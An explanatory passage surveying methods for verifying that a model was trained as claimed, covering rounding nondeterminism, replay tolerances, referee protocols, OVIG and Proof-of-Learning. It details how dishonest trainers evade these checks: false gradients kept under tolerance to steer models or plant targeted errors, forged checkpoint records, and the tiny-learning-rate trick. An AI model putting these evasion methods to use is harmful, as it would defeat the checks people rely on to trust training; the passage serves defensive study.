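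To catch the patient attacker, the processor adds up the small mismatches it finds, even those within the tolerance, and stops the run when the total exceeds a budget. Larger mismatches that still pass a more precise recomputation count against a separate limit. Ge and colleagues prove a bound on the combined deviation that can go undetected. For their GPT-2 models, the chance that a run passes with a combined deviation of more than 9.5 times the clipping limit is at most 5%. In the example with 10,000 small deviations, the combined deviation was 100 times the clipping limit.

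Checking a tenth of the steps on the trusted processor added between 4.4% and 14.9% to the training time on language-model tasks. Training entirely on that processor would have taken eight to nine times as long as on the GPU, so the processor could just keep up when it checked one step in ten. At 15% of steps, it began to fall behind, and the added time reached 30% on the largest model. On CIFAR-10, where the trusted processor was 20 times slower than the GPU, Ge and colleagues checked 2% or 5% of the steps. The chance of catching at least one of 50 false gradients is 64% at the 2% rate and 92% at the 5% rate.

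Ge and colleagues chose a threshold of 50 false steps after testing attackers who used false gradients to steer the model towards one trained without noise. With 50 false steps, the attackers gained less than one point on five of six tasks and about 2.3 points on the other. But the threshold depends on the task and the attacker's aim. With 120 false steps and the weakest of three privacy settings, one attack raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72% to 85%. Ge and colleagues also calculate that an attacker who aimed the false steps at one person's record could, in the worst case, multiply the privacy loss by hundreds. They do not claim to rule out other attacks that need only a few steps, and they did not test backdoors.

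## How does a verifier tell tampering from rounding differences?

Two honest machines can get slightly different results from the same training step, so a verifier who replays a segment can't treat every mismatch as tampering. Computers store most numbers in training in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the additions:

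$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

A GPU divides a long sum among many threads and combines their partial results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain that GPUs with different numbers of cores divide the work differently, and that delays in reading memory can also change the order of addition. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), even repeated runs on the same hardware sometimes differ.

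In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how the matrix units in several generations of Nvidia chips add numbers. Each unit adds 16 products to a running total. The Ampere generation adds the first eight products to the total and then the other eight, while the later Hopper generation adds all 16 at once. Suppose the total starts at zero, the first product is 10,000 × 10,000, the second is −10,000 × 10,000, the ninth is 1 × 1 and the rest are zero. By their account, an Ampere chip should return 1, because the large products cancel before it adds the ninth, while a Hopper chip should lose the 1 and return 0.

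Sharing a seed doesn't always produce the same random numbers either. Srivastava and colleagues tested a common PyTorch function on five types of GPU and got identical numbers only when they requested at most 40,960 at a time. When they requested one more, an older GPU produced different numbers than the others did. They solved this by generating long lists in shorter blocks.

### How small differences grow

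Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between two honest runs in one direction after $t$ steps of plain SGD. If the loss has second derivative $\lambda$ in that direction, then approximately

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\delta_t + \rho_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho_t$ is the new rounding difference. In the two-parameter network, $1 - \eta\lambda$ is 0.96, so old differences fade. But where the loss curves downwards, $\lambda$ is negative and the differences grow. With a factor of 1.01, a rounding error of $6 \times 10^{-8}$, the largest possible for a 32-bit number just above 1, grows to about 0.001 after 1,000 steps.

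Rounding changes a model much less than data order does. Srivastava and colleagues found that models trained on different GPUs ended with weights 1.1 apart on average, compared with 133 for models trained on the same examples in different orders.

Any tolerance for these differences also gives a dishonest trainer some room to tamper, and its size is hard to choose. Ge and colleagues found that honest differences in their private-training system were tiny on most steps but about ten times larger on a few, typically when an example's gradient was almost exactly at the clipping limit. A tolerance set for the ordinary steps would stop honest runs, but raising it to cover the rare steps would give an attacker that larger allowance on every step.

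### Exact agreement with rounding logs

Srivastava and colleagues tried to eliminate the rounding differences. In their method, the trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output to 32 bits before passing it on. Results from different GPUs differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually makes them identical. It fails when two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the machines rounded to two decimal places, for example, 0.1249999 would become 0.12 and 0.1250001 would become 0.13.

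The trainer therefore logs the direction in which it rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way. However, copying the direction can cause an error when the value is very close to a rounded number. Suppose the trainer gets 0.1200001 and rounds down to 0.12, while the verifier gets 0.1199999. Normal rounding would give the verifier 0.12 too, but rounding down would give 0.11. To prevent this, the trainer logs a direction only if the value is further than a set threshold from the number it rounds to. Otherwise, it logs an instruction to round normally. This works as long as the GPUs' results never differ by more than either the gap between neighbouring rounded numbers or twice the threshold.

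Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three types of Nvidia GPU. They trained ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. In every pairing, the trainer and verifier had identical weights throughout training. Rounding without the logs did not stop the runs from diverging.

When honest results are identical, the trainer and verifier can also compare their runs by hash. This doesn't work for nearly equal weights, because the slightest difference changes the whole hash. Each party builds a Merkle tree of its checkpoints, and they compare the roots. If the roots differ, they compare the two hashes directly below, follow the left branch if its hashes differ and the right branch otherwise, and repeat this until they reach a single checkpoint. This is the first checkpoint on which they disagree, and finding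 it among 1,024 checkpoints takes ten rounds. A judge then needs to replay only the training segment that ends at that checkpoint.

This search can find a single false step, which a verifier who replays a random sample of segments would probably miss. But the verifier has to repeat the whole run, and its steps took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary ones. The trainer's steps took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long because of rounding and logging. Srivastava and colleagues also list the slower high-precision arithmetic as a limitation.

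Storage is the larger burden. After compression, the logs took up 18 to 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 for ResNet-50. At that rate, the roughly 78,000 steps of the ResNet-50 run would fill more than 7 terabytes. The verifier uses hardly any of this data. For GPT-2, it had to correct about 21 roundings per step out of some 92 million logged. Rounding more coarsely, to 26 or 27 bits, made corrections unnecessary in these tests and barely affected the models, though it lengthened training. If that result held generally, the trainer would not need the logs, but nobody has shown that it does.

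The method detects any attack that changes the weights if at least one verifier is honest. The verifiers need to see the data and the model, so the method suits the owner of a secret model only if the owner trusts the verifiers.

A dishonest trainer could also misuse the rounding log. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows the verifier's GPU and can predict which values will fall near a boundary. With $n$ such values, the trainer can choose among $2^n$ models, all of which the verifier will reproduce exactly. They argue that this trainer couldn't plant a particular backdoor, because all of these models come from correct training and rounding changes the weights so little. But they measured accidental rounding differences, and a trainer who chose the directions could make the errors add up. As written, their correction rule also doesn't require the verifier's own value to be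 close to a boundary, so the trainer can nudge other values by logging false directions. The verifier could prevent this by checking the distance first. Srivastava and colleagues leave a full study of manipulated logs to later work.

### Fixed operation order and a referee

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object in *Verde* that GPUs aren't guaranteed to disagree only in the digits that rounding removes. Their software library, RepOps, makes every machine add in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps lets the GPU compute many entries at once but adds the terms of each sum one after another. Any two GPUs that follow the same arithmetic standard then get identical results, so no log is needed.

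Fixing the order leaves parts of the GPU idle, especially with small models. The table gives the extra time compared with ordinary PyTorch, at the batch size where each model slowed most.

| Model | Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Training | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Training | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
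| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

In *Verde*, a client gives the same job to at least two trainers. If they return the same model, the client accepts it. If not, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, finds out who is wrong.

The referee begins by comparing the trainers' checkpoint hashes to find the stretch in which they first disagree. The trainers then repeat only that stretch and save checkpoints closer together. They continue until they reach a single training step. With $N$ checkpoints at each level, each trainer repeats a fraction of the run equal to

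$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

This is about 5% for 20 checkpoints and 1% for 100. The 8-billion-parameter model's weights take up 32 gigabytes in 32-bit form, so 20 checkpoints need 640 gigabytes and 100 need about 3.2 terabytes.

Within the disputed step, the trainers list every operation with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. In the two-parameter network, an honest trainer reports a gradient of $(0.4, -0.2)$ and new weights of $(0.96, -0.48)$, while a dishonest one reports new weights of $(1.04, -0.48)$. If the dishonest trainer claims the gradient was $(-0.4, -0.2)$, the referee recomputes it. If the dishonest trainer reports the true gradient but uses a false one in the update, the referee can reject the update without computing anything, because its input doesn't match the gradient both trainers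 agreed on. The referee repeats at most one operation, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The client has to pay for at least two complete runs. On an A100, where the overhead for the 1-billion-parameter model is 67%, two trainers use about 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run. On the T4, they use about 9.5 times as much.

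At least one of the trainers must be honest. If all of them collude, they can return the same false model, and the referee will never get involved. If they return different false models, the referee still accepts one of them. Trainers who rent machines in the same data centre might also suffer the same fault or break-in.

RepOps currently works only in 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU per trainer. Large models usually train in lower precision on many GPUs, which would also have to add up their results in a fixed order for the training to be reproducible. Arun and colleagues expect the same approach to work for such training, but have not built it.

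Badash and colleagues let the trainer use ordinary GPU software and have the verifier simulate the GPU on a CPU. The verifier only needs to know which GPU the trainer used. In tests, the simulators exactly reproduced all 100,000 random matrix multiplications. But they are slow, and a verifier can't yet use them to replay a whole training run because they cover only matrix multiplication, not other operations such as convolution and attention.

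### Tolerances measured on honest machines

*TAO* (2025) combines a referee with tolerances. It sets the tolerance for each operation using theoretical limits on rounding error and measurements on real hardware. In a dispute, the referee checks only one operation, so rounding differences have little chance to build up. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, however, TAO's measurements concern running a finished model, whereas a verifier of training often has to replay hundreds of steps between checkpoints.

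Su and colleagues designed their system, OVIG, for such long segments. The provider trains with its usual software. Before that training starts, the customer or an outside service runs a short stretch of honest training and replays it on different GPUs to measure how much the results differ. In their experiments, Su and colleagues used ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD.

When checking a segment, the verifier has two sets of final weights, one from the replay and one from the training record. It uses the same batch to compute the gradient of the declared loss at both, then compares the two gradients entry by entry. For the two-parameter step with the flipped sign, the replayed weights of $(0.96, -0.48)$ give a gradient of $(0.384, -0.192)$. The recorded weights of $(1.04, -0.48)$ give $(0.416, -0.192)$, so the entries differ by 0.032 and 0.

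The verifier computes 23 percentiles of the sizes of the differences, from the 1st to the 100th. The provider passes only if every percentile is within its limit. The verifier does the same for relative differences, meaning each difference divided by the larger of the two gradient entries. To set the limits, the calibrator takes the largest difference seen for each entry in honest runs, computes the percentiles of these maxima and multiplies them by three.

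Percentiles of the differences between entries can reveal changes that barely affect the overall distance. Suppose honest replays differ by $10^{-8}$ in each of a million entries, so the Euclidean distance between them is $10^{-5}$. An extra difference of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in one entry raises that distance by only about 12%, but it makes the 100th percentile, which is the largest difference, about 500 times as large.

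OVIG can check a random sample of entries to save time. For a layer with 24.9 million parameters, sampling 200,000 entries cut the time to compute the percentiles from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds. With 99% confidence, each sampled percentile is within half a percentage point of its true rank. But sampling is unreliable for detecting changes to very few entries. If only 100 entries were wrong, the sample would miss all of them about 45% of the time.

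After training, the provider commits to all its checkpoints, and a random draw then selects the segments to check. A committee replays them and votes on each. If the majority rejects any segment, the provider loses its payment and some or all of its deposit.

### False rejections and deposits

Su and colleagues calibrated limits on the first 100 steps of training and applied them, without tripling them, to the next 3,000 honest steps. They used parts of four models: a language model with 4 billion parameters, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. In the worst case, the verifier wrongly rejected 13 of the 3,000 steps, or 0.433%.

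They also reused limits from one training setup in another, this time with the factor of three. Changing the verifier's GPU caused no false rejections across the three GPU types tested. But limits calibrated on mathematics problems caused 11 false rejections in 1,000 segments of training on general instructions, while limits calibrated on general instructions caused none on mathematics problems.

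These rates are for single segments, but one rejection fails the entire run. If the verifier checks 25 segments and each has an independent 0.433% chance of false rejection, an honest provider fails about 10% of the time. At 1.1%, it fails about 24% of the time. The factor of three should lower these risks when the limits come from a similar setup.

Ge and colleagues calibrate their limits for a particular combination of hardware and software, and recalibrate when it changes substantially. They used only one new run to estimate the risk of stopping an honest run, and found that risk negligible. For GPT-2 and CIFAR-10, they checked the limits only on the runs used to set them.

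False rejections also affect how large the deposit has to be. Let $p$ be the chance of catching a dishonest provider and $r$ the chance of rejecting an honest one. Under the payment rules of Su and colleagues, dishonesty is unprofitable when the amount lost from the deposit, $D$, satisfies

$$D > \frac{S + (1-p)\,G}{p - r} - P$$

where $S$ is the computing cost saved by cheating, $G$ is the value of a successful attack and $P$ is the price of the job. If $r$ is as large as $p$, no deposit is enough.

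For a one-million-step run, Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about \$493 when the committee checks 25 of 500 segments. Deterring an attacker with more to gain would require a far larger deposit. If a provider could gain \$1 million by planting a backdoor within one segment, which the committee has a 5% chance of checking, the deposit would have to be about \$21 million, even if honest providers fail verification only 0.5% of the time.

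### Five kinds of attack and the comparison with earlier methods

Four of the five kinds of attack change the training in simple ways. The provider skips one-tenth of each batch, uses an old gradient, computes in 16-bit arithmetic while claiming 32-bit, or alters some of the input. In each test, Su and colleagues corrupted 200 of 1,000 segments and had the verifier check all 1,000. It rejected every corrupted segment and no honest ones, for every model and for segments of one to 4,000 steps. In corrupted single-step segments, the differences were typically at least 700 times the limit.

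The fifth kind is harder to detect because the provider adapts to the limits. The provider adds a small term to the honest gradient that moves the model towards chosen wrong answers, and makes this term as strong as possible without failing the check. The targets were 100 test examples that the model answered correctly but with the least certainty, which made the attack easier. Without a verifier, the attack changed 86% of the targeted answers in the language model and all of them in the two classifiers, but it changed none under OVIG's limits.

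Su and colleagues gave the same attacker the chance to evade three earlier kinds of check on the language model.

| What the check examines | Strength of push allowed, where 1 is full strength | Chosen answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the model memorized recent examples (Choi and colleagues) | about 1 | 86% |
| Behaviour compared with models from six honest servers | about 0.1 | 64% |
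| Distance between weights after one step (Proof-of-Learning) | about 0.0001 | 0% |
| Gradient percentiles after one step (OVIG) | about 0.000001 | 0% |

With segments of 2,000 steps, the attacker could change every chosen answer in the language model under the distance test, but still none under OVIG. For the image classifier, the distance test let the attacker change 60% even after one step. Su and colleagues built their own versions of the other checks rather than reproducing the complete systems. Choi and colleagues designed their check to verify which data a trainer used, not to detect this attack.

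OVIG would add an estimated 14.3% to the computing needed for unverified training. The estimate is for a million steps of fine-tuning one layer of the language model, with 24.9 million parameters, by SGD. Five committee members each replay 5% of the segments, which are 2,000 steps long. Checking 1% of the segments would add 3.1%, and checking 10% would add 28.4%. None of these figures includes calibration. Five people who each replay 5% of a run would normally add at least 25%, so the estimate seems to depend on a replayed step needing much less computing than an original training step.

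Longer segments need fewer checkpoints. In this example, saving one every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts storage from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes. Su and colleagues estimate that the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues would take over 1,100 times as much storage and require 4.75 times as much work to verify. But the logs allow an exact comparison, with no tolerance for an attacker to exploit.

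### Attacks outside OVIG's tests

A false optimizer state can pass the gradient test. Suppose a provider trains honestly up to a checkpoint and then changes the velocity saved there. The weights are still correct, so the segment before the checkpoint passes. The verifier replays the next segment from the same false velocity as the provider, so that segment passes too. To find the change, the verifier has to compare the replayed velocity with the recorded one at the checkpoint. OVIG includes a consistency check for this, but Su and colleagues left such attacks out of scope and didn't test how well the check works against them.

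OVIG also relies on honest calibration. The limits come from the largest difference in any calibration run, so one bad run, caused by a dishonest calibrator or a faulty GPU, can loosen them for every later check. The customer can delegate calibration, but shouldn't let the provider do it alone. Su and colleagues make the procedure public so that the committee can repeat it, which helps only if most of the committee is honest. The committee also sees the training data, because OVIG doesn't keep the data private during a check.

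A more capable attacker might find weight changes that the gradient test barely detects. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss on the test batch is nearly flat in the direction of $\delta$, the gradients are almost the same even though the weights differ. This matters for backdoors, which hardly affect the loss on ordinary examples. Su and colleagues tested targeted wrong answers but no backdoors with triggers. Comparing the weights as well, and drawing the test batch only after the provider has committed to its checkpoints, would make such changes harder to hide.

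Small changes could also build up over a long run. The tested attack lasted 100 steps, and OVIG's one-step limits allowed changes of about one-millionth of full strength. A million such steps would add up to about one full-strength step if later training undid none of them. However, Su and colleagues consider strengths of up to about one ten-thousandth acceptable when choosing a segment length. If an attacker could keep that up for a million steps, the total would equal 100 full-strength steps, as many as in the attack without a verifier. OVIG checks each segment separately and, unlike Ge and colleagues' method, sets no limit on accumulated differences. Nobody has yet tested OVIG's gradient percentiles with such a limit.

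## Can a training record be forged without doing the training?

A tolerance for rounding differences can also help somebody forge a record without doing the training. In an ownership dispute, for example, a thief needs a record that leads to the stolen weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed settling such disputes by replay. It argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model, so the thief would save no work by stealing it. By 2022, other researchers, and then several of the original group, had forged records with much less work.

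### What Proof-of-Learning records and checks

The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps and records the examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer then encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. Without these steps, a thief could copy the record along with the model.

The verifier first checks the starting weights, which training programs usually draw from a standard distribution. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each layer's weights with that distribution. Without this test, a thief could present stolen weights as a random start. On average, the weights failed the test after seven training steps on one image network and after a single step on a larger one. A trainer who starts from an existing model must also supply a valid record for that model.

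For each epoch, the verifier then replays the $Q$ segments in which the weights moved farthest. The record passes if every replay ends within a tolerance $\delta$ of the recorded checkpoint. This tolerance must be larger than honest replay errors but smaller than the reference distance, which is the distance between two models that separate parties train from scratch.

Jia and colleagues found that repeating a single training step on CIFAR-10 gave an error of about 0.1% of the reference distance, which is the distance between two unrelated models. Repeating all 78,000 steps gave an error of about 96% of that distance, even with the same starting weights and batches. The verifier therefore has to replay short segments instead of the whole run.

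### Why forgery looked expensive

A thief can try to run training backwards from the stolen weights. With plain SGD, this means finding earlier weights $w_{t-1}$ that satisfy

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{t-1})$$

The unknown weights also appear inside the gradient, so the thief has to try candidates, and testing each one takes as much computing as a training step. Jia and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that working backwards takes at least as much computing as training. The thief must also end at weights that look random. When the researchers trained networks for 50 steps and then worked back 50 steps, the weights they reached failed the test for a random start.

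A thief can also join two genuine records. The thief trains a new network briefly from a random start, fine-tunes the stolen model for one epoch, and presents the two runs as one, so the only false step is the one connecting them. A verifier who replays 200 random steps out of 78,000 would find that step one time in 390. But the weights jump there by about the reference distance, much further than in any honest step, so a verifier who replays the largest update in each epoch will find it. Jia and colleagues therefore preferred checking the largest updates to checking random ones.

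They acknowledged that a thief who knows $Q$ could defeat this check by making $Q$ genuine updates in each epoch with a huge learning rate. To prevent this, they suggested raising $Q$, adding random checks, or testing the model's accuracy at checkpoints.

Their argument about how much computation a forgery takes assumes that the thief must find steps that training could have produced. But to pass the checks, the thief only needs checkpoints within the tolerance of the replayed ones.

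### Checkpoints closer together than the tolerance

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, used this gap to forge records. They first chose starting weights close to the stolen model's. The statistical test checks which values a layer contains but not their positions, so the forger can draw random values honestly and then rearrange them, putting the largest where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. For example, if the stolen weights are $(0.9, -0.3, 0.2)$ and the forger draws $-0.5$, $0.1$ and $0.6$, the values in that order are at a distance of 1.51 from the stolen weights. Rearranging them as $(0.6, -0.5, 0.1)$ reduces the distance to 0.37.

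The forger then fills the remaining distance with invented checkpoints, each within the tolerance of the one before. Finally, the forger slightly alters some training images so that their gradients are almost zero. Suppose one weight moves from 0.50 to 0.53 between two recorded checkpoints, and the tolerance is 0.05. Replaying the step on the altered images leaves the weight at about 0.50, only 0.03 from the recorded 0.53, so the verifier accepts a step that never took place.

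Zhang and colleagues report that, in most of their tests, the forged records gave smaller replay errors than honest records and took less work to produce. They also propose training honestly for a short time, then altering a single batch so that its gradient moves the weights all the way to those of the stolen model.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) report in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that neither research group could get the single-batch attack to work. They point out that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers to adjust, while an update to the smaller of their two networks has about 270,000. This comparison understates how much a forger can adjust, since a batch of 128 images has about 393,000 numbers. But each must be a whole number from 0 to 255, which restricts the gradients the forger can produce.

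The attack with many small steps works only if the tolerance is loose. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with checkpoints 100 steps apart and an allowed error of 10% of the reference distance. The verifier should choose these settings, not the forger. When Fang and colleagues made both the checkpoint interval and the allowed error ten times smaller, the attack failed.

They then found a simpler attack that doesn't need altered images. The forger spaces checkpoints evenly along a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen model and declares an extremely small learning rate. A replay then hardly moves the weights, whatever data the record lists. Fang and colleagues tested the attack against a verifier who replayed every segment with a tolerance of 0.8% of the reference distance, and the errors were far below that tolerance.

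The table compares the computation needed for a segment of 100 steps, based on their estimates. The unit is one forward pass of a batch through the network.

| How the segment is produced | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Honest training | about 300 |
| Altering images one batch after another (Zhang and colleagues) | at least 4,400 |
| Altering all the batches together (Zhang and colleagues) | at least 44 |
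| Declaring a tiny learning rate (Fang and colleagues) | about 1 |

The minimum figures for altering images assume a single round of adjustments. Each further round adds 4,300 forward passes if the forger alters the batches one by one, or 43 if the forger alters them together. By this count, even altering them together takes more computation than honest training from the seventh round on. The forger can still use less computation overall by claiming a run with far fewer steps, as Zhang and colleagues did.

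A verifier can stop the attack with the tiny learning rate by measuring errors relative to how far the weights moved. If $g$ is the recorded movement over a segment and $g'$ the replayed one, Fang and colleagues suggest accepting the segment only when

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \min\left(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert\right)$$

If a forged record for the two-parameter network shows a movement of 0.045 but lists a learning rate of one millionth, the replay moves the weights by only 0.00000045. The gap of about 0.045 would pass a fixed tolerance of 0.05, but it is 100,000 times the replayed movement, so the segment fails the relative test. The mismatch measure used by Nguyen and colleagues would also expose this forgery, because it divides the error by the distance the weights move in the replay. The relative test also ensures that the recorded and replayed movements point less than 60 degrees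 apart. It stopped every attack known at the time, though Fang and colleagues don't claim that it would stop all future ones.

### False steps behind a few genuine ones

Fang and colleagues also carried out the attack that Jia and colleagues had warned about. The forger places one checkpoint per epoch on the line between the random start and the stolen model. Within each epoch, the forger computes $Q$ genuine segments at a large learning rate, then fills the rest with small invented movements that lead to the next epoch's checkpoint. The verifier replays the largest movements, which are all genuine.

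With 390 steps per epoch, a checkpoint every ten steps and $Q = 5$, the forger only has to compute 50 of the 390 steps. In the researchers' tests with $Q = 5$, the verifier selected the genuine updates every time. The verifier would have exposed the forgery by replaying one more segment than the forger expected.

Replaying randomly chosen segments works well against this attack. In the example, 34 of the 39 segments in each epoch are invented, so a single random replay would land on an invented one 87% of the time. Random replays would probably miss the one false step in the glued record, which is better caught by replaying the segments with the largest movements. A verifier who wants to catch both forgeries should therefore replay some segments of each kind.

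### Obstacles to a proof of security

Fang and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently prove a repaired version secure, partly because the tolerance is hard to set. They proved that every training step has a smallest tolerance that still accepts honest replays at a chosen rate. But the proof doesn't show how to calculate it, since rounding differences depend on the machine, the software and the current weights. Even with that tolerance, some forged steps might pass.

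A verifier who replays only part of the record also has to choose steps that are certain to include a false one if the record contains any. To do this, the verifier would need to know which updates could have occurred only if certain others were correct. Optimization researchers have not worked this out for deep networks.

Even if a verifier replayed every step perfectly, a thief might still find a sequence of genuine training steps that reaches the stolen weights with less computation. For simple models whose loss has a single minimum, every complete training run ends at the same weights. Deep networks have many minima, and nobody knows whether a thief who already knows the location of one can reach it with less computation.

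Fang and colleagues found no such shortcut in their experiments. Separate runs of the same small network ended with weights about 71 apart, although the weight vector had a length of only 55. The researchers also tried training on each example individually, both from a random start and after 200 epochs of training on the stolen model's answers, and every update moved the weights further from the stolen model's. Since a batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, reordering the data is unlikely to help. The researchers also tried synthesizing data to bring the weights closer, but this tended to conflict with lowering the ordinary training loss.

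These results don't rule out better attacks, and Fang and colleagues expect that any would come from advances in learning theory. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a forgery-resistant version of Proof-of-Learning as an open problem.

### Forgers who can spend more than the training cost

A high cost of forgery protects a model's owner but not a regulator. Suppose a model costs \$1 million to train and a convincing false record costs \$2 million. A thief has no use for the false record, because training a similar model would cost half as much. But a developer who faces a \$50 million claim for training on pirated books would save money by spending \$2 million on a false record to defeat the claim.

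This developer also has the real checkpoints and only needs to find permitted data that fit them, while a thief has to find a whole training path to the stolen weights. The failed searches by Fang and colleagues are therefore little evidence that a developer couldn't forge a record.

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The verifier should reject a false account of the training data even if the forger uses more computing than the original training did, within feasible limits. They offer practical tests that work towards this goal but don't claim to have proved them secure.

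Their first defence is the seed derived from the dataset, which also protects against reordering attacks. For a dataset of examples $d_1, \dots, d_a$, it is

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,|\,H(d_2)\,|\cdots|\,H(d_a)\,|\,s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and the bars join strings. The trainer can choose only the 32-bit number $s_{\text{rand}}$, which allows several runs on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights, the data order and which examples to hold back for validation.

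Generating the starting weights from a seed that depends on the training data prevents the forger from choosing convenient starting weights. It also makes synthesized data useless in the known attacks, because adjusting an image to suit particular weights would change the seed and therefore the weights.

A forger could still try many seeds, hoping one leads to the desired final weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for most deep networks. Swapping units within a layer doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer with 100 units has about $10^{158}$ equivalent arrangements, and training from a random start is equally likely to reach any of them. The argument assumes that most of these arrangements lie far apart. It doesn't apply to linear models, where training from any start can reach the same minimum.

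The seed alone can't prove which data the trainer used. A dishonest developer could calculate the seed from permitted texts, start from the correct weights, and then train on something else. The verifier therefore also has to test whether the checkpoints show signs of training on the declared data.

### What a checkpoint has just memorized

Right after training on an example, a model tends to do slightly better on it than on similar examples it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this by

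$$M(d, W) = \frac{1}{|D_v|}\sum_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) \;-\; L(d, W)$$

Here $d$ is a training example, $W$ is a checkpoint and $D_v$ is the set of validation examples. The first term is the average loss on these unseen examples. The verifier looks mainly at how much $M$ rises over a segment:

$$\Delta_M = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$$

Suppose the average validation loss falls from 3.40 to 3.38 during a segment, while the loss on one training example falls from 3.42 to 3.30. The example's $M$ rises from $-0.02$ to $0.08$, so $\Delta_M$ is 0.10. Measuring the example's loss relative to the validation loss removes the improvement that comes from the model getting better at language in general.

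The researchers trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of the data from each 1,000-step segment was highest at the checkpoint that ended the segment, then faded gradually. The same pattern appeared in language models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

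The same measurement can test the data order. If a segment's declared examples were selected at random from the whole dataset, about half would have a $\Delta_M$ above the dataset's median. The probability that at least 600 out of 1,000 would is less than one in a billion.

The test takes little compute because the verifier calculates losses rather than gradients, and only on samples of the data. For each segment, it uses four samples, each 1% of the segment's size. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as calculating a gradient, so the total is $4 \times 0.01 / 3$, or about 1.3% of the compute used for training. Replaying suspicious segments takes additional compute.

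### Glued and interpolated runs, added and omitted data

Choi and colleagues tested a glued record whose checkpoints switched from one GPT-2 run to another halfway through. The weights jumped at the join, as in the earlier tests of Proof-of-Learning. Memorization also revealed the switch, because the first checkpoint after the join showed no traces of the segments before it, whereas an honest checkpoint still shows traces of several earlier segments.

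A forger can hide the jump by interpolating, which means inserting invented checkpoints between the two runs. In the researchers' test, the forger placed them so that the validation loss followed the same curve as in honest training. But the invented checkpoints had not memorized the data listed for their segments, and a 1% sample was enough to show this. The attack with the tiny learning rate also uses interpolated checkpoints, so it should fail for the same reason. A forger could briefly train each invented checkpoint on the listed data, but Choi and colleagues expect this to move the weights far enough to arouse suspicion.

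Undeclared data are harder to find because the verifier can't measure memorization of examples that the trainer hasn't disclosed. In these experiments, the trainer enlarged one segment by 50% with more text of the same kind, or by 5% with computer code. The test on the declared examples showed nothing unusual, but either addition made the weights move noticeably further than in neighbouring segments. When the verifier replayed the enlarged segment without the extra data, the result did not match the record.

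A trainer can avoid this spike by adding data to every segment, but then replaying almost any segment will expose the fraud. The method fails when the trainer adds a modest amount of data to only a few segments. Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so even the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens. A long novel has perhaps 130,000, or about 0.03% of a segment. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

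It can detect fairly small omissions. The verifier finds the share of the declared examples whose $\Delta_M$ falls in the bottom tenth of the range for validation examples. If the trainer skipped a fraction $\kappa$ of the segment, the skipped examples should behave like validation examples, so about 10% of them fall in that range. Examples that the model did train on should rarely do so. If $b$ is the share for those examples, the share for the whole segment is

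$$q = (1-\kappa)\,b + 0.1\,\kappa \;\ge\; 0.1\,\kappa$$

Dividing $q$ by 0.1 therefore gives an upper limit on $\kappa$. If $b$ is 1% and the trainer skipped half the data, $q$ is 5.5% and the limit is 55%. In tests with 5%, 50% and 95% of the data missing, this limit consistently distinguished honest segments from dishonest ones. Because it is only an upper limit, a high value doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to replay the segment.

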